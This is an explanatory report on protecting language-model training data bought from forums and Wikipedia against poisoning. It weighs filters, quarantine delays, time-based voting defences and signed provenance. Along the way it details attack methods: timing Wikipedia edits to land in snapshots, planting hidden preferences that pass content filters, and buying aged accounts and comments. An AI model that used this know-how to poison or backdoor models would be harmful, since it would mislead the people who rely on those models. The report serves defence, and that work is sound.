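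To use this as a filter, a lab needs a model that has already trained on the data. It could train a small one on each month's feed and discard it afterwards. The lab also needs to know what to ask the model. It could routinely test whether the model had begun to prefer certain brands, but it couldn't ask about a trigger it had never heard of.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores identify the right text in *Under the Influence*. They trained pairs of small models, one with and one without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then looked for those sentences among the highest-scoring examples. These examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

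Poisoning makes the search harder because it usually involves many documents. If 250 posts repeat the same claim, removing one changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. One method, TRAK, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in a single document, but less than 10 per cent when it appeared in 50. Another, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. A keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

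This happens partly because the standard calculation scales each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once the model has learned a claim thoroughly, p is close to 1 and the words it learned the claim from hardly count. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

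Influence scores also take a lot of computation, and they can favour examples that resemble a test answer in wording over those that share its meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) instead traced behaviour to concepts represented inside the model. Simple approximations of this method performed about as well as standard influence functions and ran more than ten times faster. This approach might help a lab look for a general bias towards one company, if the lab already suspects that bias.

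### Asking a language model to read the data

A language model can be used to check whether a claim is true or a recommendation seems planted, but the published results are poor. Furukawa and Oprea's model reviewer caught 4.1 per cent of the poison in their maths data. Zhang and Jiang's team tested six language models on finding the errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the three human checkers scored 0.92 among themselves. The strongest current models may well be better at finding such errors.

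In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data that may contain no errors. They had one model write short answers to everyday requests while favouring a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer in which their filters found a reference to the target or a positive view of it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. One remaining answer in the pro-British data converted 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. The fine-tuned models still named the target as their favourite far more often than models trained on clean answers, which almost never did.

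The team tried 11 defences. In one, they gave GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, a description of how the attack worked, what its target was and which model had written the data. GPT-5.1-mini caught 1.4 to 5.8 per cent of the poison, depending on the target. After training on what remained of the pro-Catholic data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 66 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when the team removed a random tenth of the data instead. Paraphrasing every answer lowered the figure only to 44 per cent.

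The same reviewer did catch every poisoned example of an ordinary backdoor with a visible trigger. The researchers suspect that the hidden preference lies in slight tendencies of wording and framing. If so, a more capable reviewer may also fail when it examines answers one at a time. Questioning the finished model worked better. A judge noticed something odd in every test of a model with an open preference, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

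Phantom Transfer's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so a few hundred such posts would probably have no effect in a pretraining set of trillions of tokens. All the examples in the paper's main datasets were poisoned. In further tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, by contrast, needed roughly the same number of documents regardless of the size of the training set. The risk from Phantom Transfer is greater in post-training, especially if a lab builds a small dataset on a specialised subject and one company wrote most of the forum's answers on it.

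### Combining filters

If two filters each catch 90 per cent of poisoned posts and their errors are independent, together they catch 99 per cent, because the second catches 90 per cent of what the first misses. Text filters are unlikely to be that independent. A fluent, original post that recommends a bad product can pass deduplication, a quality classifier and an anomaly detector, largely because its wording is normal.

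Each additional filter also removes more clean data. A filter that wrongly removes 5 per cent of ten million posts deletes half a million of them to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. A lab may accept a smaller dataset, but the losses will be greater for rare subjects, because posts about them are more likely to look unusual. An anomaly filter could remove the one correct answer about an obscure boiler fault and keep a hundred answers about common faults.

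Account information is a better complement because it doesn't depend on the wording of the posts. If 25 accounts wrote the 250 posts, finding one account exposes ten posts. An attacker can use a new account for every post, but then has to obtain 250 accounts and keep the platform from linking them.

### What the platform sees and what the lab sees

Most of this information stays with the platform. The table sets out the usual division for a forum, though a contract could change it.

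| Evidence | Platform | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses, devices and login times | Yes | No |
| Accounts that post or vote together | Yes, including hidden voting records | Only what public posts and scores reveal |
| Removed posts and banned accounts | Yes, with reasons | Only what the feed reports |
| The same claim on unrelated websites | Only if it looks for it | Yes, in its other training data |
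| Effect on a trained model | Not usually | Yes, through test models |

Reddit already acts on much of its evidence, and its automated checks begin when someone creates an account, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* reports that the site cancels nearly two million inauthentic votes a day. A lab that recorded a comment's score before Reddit cancelled the fake votes would keep the inflated number unless Reddit sent a correction through the feed.

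Wikipedia's paid feed, Wikimedia Enterprise, shows that a platform can pass on more than text and a score. Each article comes with the latest editor's edit count, join date and user groups, any restrictions on who may edit the page, and a model's estimate of how likely other editors are to undo the latest edit. Its *Parsed References with Scoring Models* adds scores for missing citations and risky sources, which could help a lab find articles that cite the Pravda network.

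A high score is weak evidence of manipulation, because editors may reverse a change just for being clumsy. In a sample record for the 2024 Summer Olympics article, an editor with 1,632 edits had tried to simplify one table cell, and the model gave the change a 72 per cent chance of being undone. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* describes the information as context, not a judgement of whether an edit is good or bad.

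A forum feed would need similar fields for each post: the age of the account, how many of its earlier posts moderators had removed, whether it had passed a check for automation, and how many votes the platform had cancelled. The most useful addition would be a group label shared by accounts that the platform believes one operator controls. Reddit could use addresses and devices to assign the label and send only the label, so the lab would not receive data that might identify someone asking anonymously about an illness. The lab could then limit how much text it takes from any one group, even if it couldn't prove the group was malicious.

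Labs also have to tell platforms what they find. A lab might notice that posts praising a little-known peptide closely match text on a seller's website, which Reddit's own systems may never examine. It could send Reddit the posts and ask whether the accounts behind them are connected. Public announcements can help too. Zhang and Jiang's team used Reddit posts to find the addresses of all three tools whose output reached Common Crawl.

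None of these fields is reliable on its own, because people sell old accounts with respectable histories. The platform may also recognise an operation only weeks after delivering the operation's posts to the lab. A ban notice is then useful only if it identifies every post the lab already holds from the banned account.

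## How much protection comes from waiting before ingesting?

A filter that runs when a post arrives can use only what the lab knows at that point. If the lab waits a few weeks before training on the post, readers have time to complain, moderators may remove it, and the platform may discover who was behind the account. How much this helps depends on how quickly the platform finds bad content and whether the lab hears about it.

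### Timing an edit to the copy

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes. A malicious edit made at a random moment will therefore probably disappear before anyone copies the article. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can improve the odds by timing the edit. Wikipedia does not let crawlers scrape the live site, so developers train on snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes. In this attack, called frontrunning, the attacker edits an article just before the snapshot process reaches it. A volunteer may undo the edit five minutes later, but the malicious text stays in the snapshot because nobody goes back to correct it.

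At the time of the study, English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, and a full run took nearly a day. The pace hardly changed between runs, so an attacker could predict when a program would reach a given article:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

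Wikimedia announces when each snapshot run starts, but not when it copies each article. The team worked out those times by using Wikimedia's published edit times and checking which edits had made it into the previous snapshot. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the true time, which was itself uncertain by roughly another half hour.

An attacker has to edit an article before the snapshot copies it, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to undo the change. The team examined 18 months of reversals and found that about 32 per cent took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker making one well-timed attempt per article could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison, mostly because smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and their timing is more predictable. The median was 8.2 per cent and the highest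 figure was 25.3 per cent.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could edit that much of Wikipedia without running into rate limits and bans. But an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in a snapshot would need only about 3,850 edits at the English rate. The researchers made no edits themselves, and their estimate covers only edits that volunteers eventually undo. An attacker doesn't need to time a false statement that nobody notices, because it will still be there when the snapshot is taken.

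### Making the timing harder

One defence the team proposed is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep the false text in place all day to be sure of success. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If copying takes 24 hours, the chance that the program reaches an article during those 2.5 hours is

2.5 / 24 ≈ 10.4%

The team therefore put the protected share of articles at 89.5 per cent. That is probably a little optimistic, because a tenth of reversals took more than a day, and those alone would add at least 2.4 hours to the average reversal time. The remaining 10.5 per cent is not comparable with the 6.5 per cent for frontrunning with no defence, because the lower figure rests on pessimistic assumptions about how well the attacker can time an edit. An attacker with spare accounts could weaken this defence by restoring the text whenever a volunteer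 removed it.

Under the other, more thorough proposal, Wikimedia would copy each article, hold the copy for a set period, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. It would ignore changes by anyone else, because an attacker could otherwise delete good text just before the period ended. On English Wikipedia, volunteers made half of their reversals within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Holding the copy for a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the vandalism left in it by 80 per cent.

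### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. The snapshots have since changed, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, Wikimedia (2026) dropped the mid-month run and introduced a new set of exports, which it described as more stable. The announcement did not mention poisoning. By August, Wikimedia's downloads page listed the older text files as deprecated, but the engineers had no plan to remove the file of current articles, which is popular with people who process Wikipedia in bulk.

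The new exports still start on a fixed public date, the 1st of the month, according to Wikimedia's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. Wikimedia builds the export of current text from a table that it updates once a day, according to *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. The deadline for an edit to any article is therefore probably the table's last update before the export. If so, frontrunning may have become easier, because an attacker has to predict only one deadline instead of a separate one for each article.

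A lab can add the delay itself because Wikimedia also exports every past version of each article. With the November export, for example, a lab could rebuild each article as it stood on 1 October and leave out any edit that volunteers undid during October. The new files come with checksums, but these only show that a download is intact.

### Quarantine on a live feed

A live feed copies each post soon after it appears, so an attacker can get a malicious post into the feed before moderators act on it, without knowing any schedule. To keep such posts out of training, the lab needs to act on the moderators' decisions before it finalizes its training set.

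A quarantine period is a fixed wait between receiving content and allowing it into training. With a 30-day quarantine, a comment that arrives on 1 March becomes available on 31 March if it is still on the platform. Any edit should restart the wait. Otherwise a seller could post a harmless question about cholesterol, wait a month and then add a link to an app. On Wikipedia, this rule would permanently keep frequently edited articles out of training, so the lab should keep using the older version of an article until the new one has completed its quarantine.

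Waiting helps only if the lab learns what changed in the meantime. Just before training, it has to apply every deletion, edit and ban that the platform has reported since each post arrived. Bans are especially useful because one ban can remove everything an account wrote, including posts that left quarantine months earlier. The lab therefore has to apply these changes to its whole collection, not just the latest month's posts.

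Deletion notices can go missing. Wikimedia's engineers built an internal copy of its text from a stream of changes, then found it seemed to have missed every page deletion. In another check, they found about 10 million mismatches, again mostly deletions. Wikimedia planned to compare recent records daily with a copy of the live database and list any that were missing or different. A lab can't access Reddit's database, but it could send Reddit the IDs of the posts it holds and ask which are still public.

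Random timing can also help. If a lab picks the date for fixing its training set at random from a 30-day window, and moderators remove a planted post after one day on average, a single burst of posts has about a one in 30 chance of being online on that date. This doesn't work against someone who posts steadily, because

planted posts online = posts per day × average days each one lasts

An attacker who adds 50 posts a day, each lasting five days, has about 250 online on any date the lab chooses to collect data. A 30-day quarantine would stop most of these posts, since moderators would have removed them long before the quarantine ended.

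### How long should the wait be?

No platform seems to have published how quickly it removes planted content, but Wikimedia has figures for reverted edits in general. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) examined 467 million reverted edits across all the foundation's sites to determine how far back a daily job should look for edits that had since been undone. Wikimedia concluded that a 48-hour window missed nearly half of them.

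The same figures can give a rough idea of what a quarantine achieves. If a platform eventually catches a share d of planted posts, and makes a share F(T) of those catches within T days, then

share of planted posts that survive = 1 − d × F(T)

The number of posts an attacker needs is the number that must survive divided by this share. Graf and colleagues did a similar calculation with their inclusion probability. The table is for an attacker who wants 250 posts to survive, and it doesn't account for the lab's own filters.

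| Quarantine | Share of reversals made by then | Posts needed if the platform catches all of them eventually | Posts needed if it catches only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 250 | 250 |
| 2 days | 55% | 557 | 345 |
| 7 days | 62% | 653 | 362 |
| 30 days | 70% | 837 | 385 |
| 90 days | 77% | 1,089 | 407 |
| 1 year | 87% | 1,863 | 441 |

On these figures, the first two days of waiting add more to the attacker's work than the next four weeks do. If the platform never detects half of the planted posts, even an endless quarantine only doubles the number the attacker needs, to 500.

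Obvious vandalism is removed much faster than this. If volunteers make 90 per cent of reversals within a day, as Carlini and colleagues estimate, a one-day quarantine would raise the number from 250 to 2,500. Their method identified reversals by the comments editors left and assumed that each one undid the edit just before it, which makes removal look quicker than it was. The engineer's method counts every edit that disappears when a page returns to an earlier version, including honest edits, so it probably makes removal look slower than it was. Slow reversals also happen on well-known sites. On English Wikipedia alone, about 45 million edits lasted more than 90 days before someone undid them.

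A planted recommendation is probably closer to the slow end because it doesn't look like vandalism. The number of readers matters too. A comment in a thread that nobody reads gets no more scrutiny in 30 days than in 30 minutes, and Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to choose quiet articles and languages with few moderators. If the platform supplied view counts, a lab could require a minimum number of views as well as days.

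### Measuring an attack by time

Most defences with a mathematical guarantee assume a limit on how many examples the attacker can plant. That is hard to justify on a forum, where one person can always write more posts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limited the attack by time instead. They gave every training example a birth date, meaning the date it became available to collect, and defined two measures:

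earliness = end of data collection − date of the first poisoned example + 1

duration = date of the last poisoned example − date of the first poisoned example + 1

If a lab collects data until the end of December and an attacker plants posts in September and October, the attack's earliness is four months and its duration is two months. Neither measure depends on the number of posts. Both also cover attackers who remove good examples, for instance by getting honest posts taken down.

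This protection depends on attackers being unable to backdate their posts. Users normally can't make a new comment look three years old, but a dishonest employee or an intruder in the platform's database might be able to. A lab can protect itself by using the date it first received the text, an option Wang and Feizi suggest for continuous collection. The lab would need to date each edit the same way, or an attacker could hide new text in an old post.

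### Seven models and a vote

The temporal aggregation defence trains a separate model on each period's data and takes a majority vote of the most recent models. It applies to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. For example, a lab might use one to label incoming posts as spam or genuine.

Suppose the lab has seven such models, each trained on a different month, and an attacker was active only in the last two months. The attacker could have affected only the two newest models, even with a million posts. Four of the five older models label a certain post as spam, and one labels it genuine. If the attacker controls both of the newest models, the vote is still four to three for spam.

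In general, the attacker can't change the answer if

votes for the leading answer ≥ votes for a rival + number of models the attacker could affect + 1

where only the older models' votes count, and the condition must hold for every rival answer. Here it is 4 ≥ 1 + 2 + 1. The final 1 allows for ties, which a fixed rule might settle in the rival's favour. Had the older models split three to two, the attacker could have turned the result into four to three the other way.

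If the lab knows that the attack lasted two months but not when it happened, it needs a larger majority, because the attack may have changed two of the votes it counts. With two possible labels, six of the seven models would have to agree. If each model instead trains on three consecutive months of data, two months of poison can affect four of the seven.

Wang and Feizi tested the method by sorting about 192,000 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month's headlines was right 54.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was only slightly lower when 24 monthly models voted. For a sizeable share of the headlines, no attack could have changed the answer if it had started within the last eight to eleven months or lasted no more than six to nine months. Wang and Feizi calculated these limits from the models' votes without running any attacks.

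### Why this doesn't carry over to a chatbot

Two good answers to a question about a boiler rarely use the same words, so there is no obvious way to count votes. A lab could have the models vote on each token, since choosing the next token is a kind of classification. But several next tokens are often reasonable, so the vote would split and few tokens would get the majority the guarantee requires. The lab would also have to run seven large models for every token, at about seven times the cost.

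Wang and Feizi argue that the extra computation can be small. A company that retrains every month can keep its old models, and the models can share most of their processing. In their experiment, all the models used the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa, with a small classifier for each month. A large chatbot needs far more text than one month of a feed supplies, so separate versions would also have to share a pretrained base. If that base were trained on poisoned text, all seven votes could be affected, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

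The method is much better suited to the classifiers a lab uses to filter its feed. These are small enough to run in groups, and attackers have a reason to poison them.

Some developers use continual pretraining, which updates an existing model with newer text instead of starting again. This leaves only one model, so there is no vote, and each version inherits whatever the previous one learned. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues added fresh poison in a series of updates, so their experiments don't show whether a few posts in each month's feed would build up into a working backdoor.

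### Patient attackers

Someone who posts 125 times a day for a year plants text in every month of the feed. With seven monthly models, an attacker active for the last four months may control a majority of them. Neither the vote nor a short quarantine offers much protection against such a campaign unless the platform finds and removes the posts.

An attacker can also prepare accounts by answering questions honestly for a year before recommending anything. This makes quarantine less effective, because moderators are less likely to suspect a long-standing member and the recommendation may stay up longer than any reasonable waiting period. It doesn't affect the vote, because earliness is measured from the first poisoned post, not from the day the account opened.

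### What the lab gives up

Platforms charge for fresher data. Wikimedia Enterprise gives free accounts a new snapshot every month and asks customers who want newer data to contact its sales team. A lab that pays for the live stream of edits and then waits 30 days trains on text about as old as the free snapshot, though it also gets a detailed record of what editors undid in the meantime.

For a general model, an extra month may hardly matter, because training and testing take months anyway, but it matters more for subjects that change quickly. In Wang and Feizi's experiment, a model trained on the latest month of headlines identified 59.0 per cent of the world news stories, while one trained on the latest twelve months identified only 25.6 per cent. For travel stories, the longer period raised accuracy from 52.3 to 62.3 per cent. The test mixed old text with new and did not measure delay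 directly, but it suggests that a lab should set different waits for different subjects, since a month's delay matters much less for advice about boilers than for a software library released last week.

Waits could also vary by source. Staff-written articles that an editor has checked might need only a day or two, mainly to catch corrections, while comments from new accounts could wait for months.

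A lab can still use quarantined posts for retrieval while the training copy waits, so that its chatbot can answer questions about this week's software. But the wait doesn't protect retrieval, which is where the documented manipulation campaigns have succeeded.

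## What can provenance attestation prove about a feed?

A 30-day quarantine works only if the lab can trust the date on each post. An intruder who inserts a new comment into last March's records avoids the quarantine. Provenance attestation, a verifiable statement of where and when data originated and whether anyone has altered it since, is a good defence against this tampering.

A valid signature on a comment is no evidence that the comment is accurate, but people often expect provenance attestation to show accuracy too. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends provenance checks "to help ensure that only accurate and reliable data is used". "Verified" can mean any of four things when applied to data, and each needs different support.

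| Claim about a comment | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The lab holds exactly what the platform sent | A hash | Someone altered the comment before the platform hashed it |
| It came from this platform and existed by this date | A digital signature and a timestamp | An intruder stole the signing key |
| A particular person, or at least a human, wrote it | The author's own signature, or a human check on the account | The owner sold the account, or pasted in a chatbot's text |
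| It is true | Nothing in the attestation | Everything |

### Signing one batch of comments

Suppose Reddit sends a lab a batch of ten million comments. Reddit first has to write each comment in an agreed format, with the text, account and posting time in a fixed order, because an extra space would make the same comment count as different data. It then runs each record through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing one letter of the record gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write another text with the same hash.

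Next, Reddit combines the hashes in pairs. With only four records, A, B, C and D, the calculation is

h₁ = H( H(A) ‖ H(B) )

h₂ = H( H(C) ‖ H(D) )

root = H( h₁ ‖ h₂ )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. This structure is a Merkle tree. Changing a word in C changes H(C), which changes h₂ and therefore the root.

Reddit signs the root with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outside timestamping service then signs the root together with the current time, without ever receiving the comments.

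When the batch arrives, the lab recalculates the root from the records and checks both signatures. If the roots differ, it can compare hashes further down the tree to find the record that changed.

A single hash of the whole file would be enough for that check. The tree is useful later, when someone wants to verify one comment without seeing the rest. To prove that C was in the batch of four, the lab needs to produce only C, H(D) and h₁. In a batch of ten million, the proof takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, so a lab could show an auditor that a comment came from Reddit without handing over anyone else's comments.

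The tree also lets the lab erase a comment's text, because the rest of the batch will still verify if the lab keeps the comment's hash. But anyone with the hash could recover a short comment such as "me too" by guessing the text, hashing the guess and finding a match. Reddit can prevent this by adding a random value to each record before hashing it, if the lab erases that value along with the text.

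### What signing adds to a secure connection

Encrypted connections already give labs some of this protection. When a lab requests data from Reddit over one, its software confirms that the server belongs to Reddit and that nobody changed the data on the way. But the connection leaves no proof that the lab can check afterwards. If an intruder alters the files in the lab's storage two months later, the lab needs a stored hash or signature to detect the change. The NSA's guidance advises verifying the training database at the start of every training run, and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

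The timestamp prevents backdating. A comment added to the March records in June will not match the root from March. Wang and Feizi's voting defence depends on this. The timestamp also limits the damage if someone steals Reddit's signing key, because the lab can still trust batches timestamped before the theft. However, it shows only that a comment existed by a certain time, so the lab still relies on Reddit to report when the user wrote it.

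A platform should hash comments soon after people post them. In 2016, Huffman secretly edited users' comments that were already on Reddit. If Reddit had been signing records only at delivery, the edited versions would have carried valid signatures. If it had hashed new comments every hour and sent each root hash to an outside timestamping service, his versions would not have matched the timestamped hashes.

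A dishonest platform, or an intruder who controls one, could also send different text to different customers. Carlini and colleagues suggest borrowing from certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Reddit could publish the root of each batch without revealing any comments. Google and OpenAI could then confirm that they received the same data, if their contracts covered the same fields. Outsiders don't know whether Reddit signs its feeds.

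### Split-view poisoning

Hashes are most effective against an attack that Carlini and colleagues described alongside frontrunning. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the pictures later, sometimes years later, when the owners of some addresses have let them expire. An attacker can buy one of those addresses and replace the picture. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because users receive a different picture from the one the dataset's maker saw.

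At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either of two large image datasets, about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. An attack could succeed with far fewer. When researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, a model trained on it misclassified the targeted image 60 per cent of the time.

The researchers also bought several expired addresses from each of ten datasets to see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. They logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

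To catch pictures that change after they are listed, the dataset's maker records a hash of each one when adding it to the list, and users discard any that no longer match. A picture that was malicious from the start would still pass. The check can also discard a lot of good data, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to fool those hashes.

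Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and the team added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program used for most of the downloads it saw. Three datasets released after the team first published its findings have no hashes. Two older face datasets included hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

Most of a licensed feed isn't open to this attack because the platform delivers the text itself. The exceptions are items the feed supplies only as links, such as pictures on other websites. A lab would also be exposed if it kept only the ID of each comment and fetched the text again before training. The Reddit user who asked about cholesterol and later added a link to a peptide app could have changed the post between the two fetches. A hash would reveal the edit, and the lab could then restart the post's quarantine.

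### Standards for pictures and datasets

Content Credentials are the best-known way to attach provenance to a single item. They follow a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a picture. The record lists how the picture was made and edited, and it includes a hash that ties it to that picture. Leica began selling a camera with this feature in 2023, and OpenAI started attaching credentials to its generated images in 2024. ISO, the international standards body, has been working on ISO 22144, a standard based on the C2PA specification.

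The system suits files, which have room for extra data. A forum comment is usually just a string of characters, and anyone who copies the words leaves the credentials behind. Software can hide credentials in a text as invisible characters, but a lab's cleaning software would probably remove them. A platform that signs whole batches avoids this problem, because the signature stays outside the text.

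Credentials are more practical for news articles, which a publisher could sign one by one. The signature would confirm that the newspaper published the article, but it would also confirm this for a sponsored article that an advertiser wrote. The NSA warns in its guidance that this metadata alone cannot show whether content is true.

Other standards describe whole datasets. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, published its Data Provenance Standards in July 2024. Nineteen of the alliance's members wrote them, including American Express, IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, according to Cybersecurity Dive. OASIS (2025), a nonprofit standards organisation, then announced a committee to develop them further, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. Lisa Bobbitt, the committee's co-chair, described eight categories of metadata in her talk *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy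 AI*. She said AI developers need to know who is responsible for data, what has happened to it and how people are using it.

In *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, Bobbitt (2026) asked the committee's eight voting members to approve a draft for public review. Six members, all from Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data, voted yes. OASIS (2026) published the draft, dated 7 May, and asked for expert comments.

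IBM describes applying the Alliance's standards to its own data, and OASIS reports that the metadata is now part of model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. No forum or AI lab appears to have announced a licensed feed that uses the standards. Such a label for Reddit's feed might give the source, collection dates and licence terms, all of which could be correct even if someone had planted 250 of the comments.

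### What the security agencies advise

The NSA's guidance is the most complete official advice on securing training data. Besides hashes and signatures, it recommends an append-only record of every change, so that no single organisation can alter data unnoticed. When a lab cleans or reformats an item, it should store the result as a new entry and document what it changed. The guidance also recommends quantum-resistant signatures, which should remain secure even if quantum computers become powerful enough to break the signatures commonly used today.

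The guidance is voluntary. It mainly addresses organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and doesn't report how many have followed it. It suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data is free from *known* compromised material. A platform could honestly sign such a certificate while its feed carried hundreds of planted comments that nobody had found yet. The agencies concede that it is impractical to prescribe precise filtering methods.

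Two parts of the guidance fit a licensed feed badly. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but five months later Souly and colleagues reported that extra clean data gave almost no protection against their backdoor. It also treats slow changes in a model's performance as probably innocent and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack, but an attacker who posts a few comments a day for a year would produce a slow change.

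### Checking for a human

Reddit announced new checks on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Permitted automated accounts now carry an "App" label. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day. If an account shows signs of automation, Reddit may ask for evidence that a person is behind it and restrict the account if it receives none. Huffman said such requests would be rare, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

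This policy would make a "verified human" field in the feed misleading. Reddit has never asked most honest users to prove they are human, so a lab that gave extra weight to verified accounts would mainly be favouring accounts that once looked like bots. The field would need at least three values (passed, failed and never asked), with the date and method of any check.

The main methods are passkeys and face recognition on the user's own device. A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone, computer or security device, and using it normally requires someone to touch a sensor, look at a camera or enter a PIN. Software can imitate these actions unless the website accepts only approved devices. A real touch shows only that someone was present, and one person could touch the same phone for fifty accounts.

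Reddit is also considering World ID, a system co-founded by Sam Altman, who also co-founded OpenAI. It scans people's eyes and aims to give each person only one ID, which could let Reddit limit accounts per person without learning anyone's name. A limit would do more against a poisoning campaign than proof that a human was present, because an attacker who needs 250 accounts would have to find 250 people if each could have only one. Reddit hasn't announced a limit, and in an interview quoted by Biometric Update, Huffman said the question is whether a human is using the site "regardless of the tooling".

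### The cost to anonymity

Social Media Today reported that after an earlier controversy over covert AI accounts, Huffman promised that Reddit would never want to know users' names. Reddit prefers outside services that confirm a person is present without revealing the person's identity to Reddit or learning which Reddit account is involved. Slashdot reports that age-verification laws may require government IDs in Britain, Australia and some US states, which would leave Reddit less choice there.

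Collecting IDs creates a new risk even when the platform doesn't hold them. In 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users. A person asking Reddit how to stop drinking has good reason to worry about a breach like this, and may not post. If labs required every author to be verified, they could lose some of the candid discussion that makes a forum worth paying for.

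Reddit can already tell a good deal about an account without knowing its owner's name. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026), written by a former Reddit moderator, describes internal spam notes that Reddit accidentally showed to moderators in 2021. One note listed a comment's spam score, the account's age and karma (its total score from votes), its internet and email providers, and details of the browser. The system has probably changed since, but such records could link accounts to one operator without face scans.

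McKay (2026) reports in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* that Huffman confirmed the planned login requirement in October 2026. The requirement would let Reddit connect more of what people read with what they post, which might help it recognise fake accounts but would reduce readers' privacy.

### Bought accounts and pasted text

An account can pass a check and belong to someone else the next day. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) collected sellers' advertised prices on 2 November. A new Reddit account cost about 9 cents, and one registered in 2022 cost 56 cents. One seller offered custom comments from old accounts for 20 cents each. At that price, the 4,500 comments in the earlier illustration of a poisoned feed would cost $900, if the seller delivered them and Reddit left them up.

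The listings didn't advertise accounts that had passed Reddit's human check. Those would presumably cost more, since a seller has to complete the check before handing the account over. Reddit could repeat the check when an account moves to a new device or its activity suddenly changes, though honest users who buy new phones would also have to repeat it.

Someone who keeps their account can still paste in text from a chatbot, which Reddit's rules allow unless a community bans it. Over about four months, University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating community where users award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Using invented identities, including a rape victim and a worker at a domestic violence shelter, the researchers won 137 deltas. According to Novaknown, the other users reportedly didn't notice.

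Novaknown argues that these accounts would have passed Reddit's new check because a researcher was behind each one. That seems right for a check that only tests whether a person is behind the account. A limit of one account per person would have made the experiment harder, but it wouldn't have revealed that a model wrote the comments.

### A paid falsehood with valid signatures

Suppose a plumber has used the same Reddit account for six years and has passed a check that he is human. A water-filter company pays him to write that its filter removes lead, although the company's own tests found that it doesn't. He types the comment himself. Reddit hashes it within the hour, signs the batch and delivers it. The lab correctly confirms that every signature is valid, because nobody has tampered with the data. After 30 days the comment leaves quarantine.

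Human verification makes this campaign more expensive. If real people wanted $10 for each comment, 4,500 comments would cost $45,000 instead of $900. That might deter a small spammer, but it is a modest advertising budget for a company with a product to sell.

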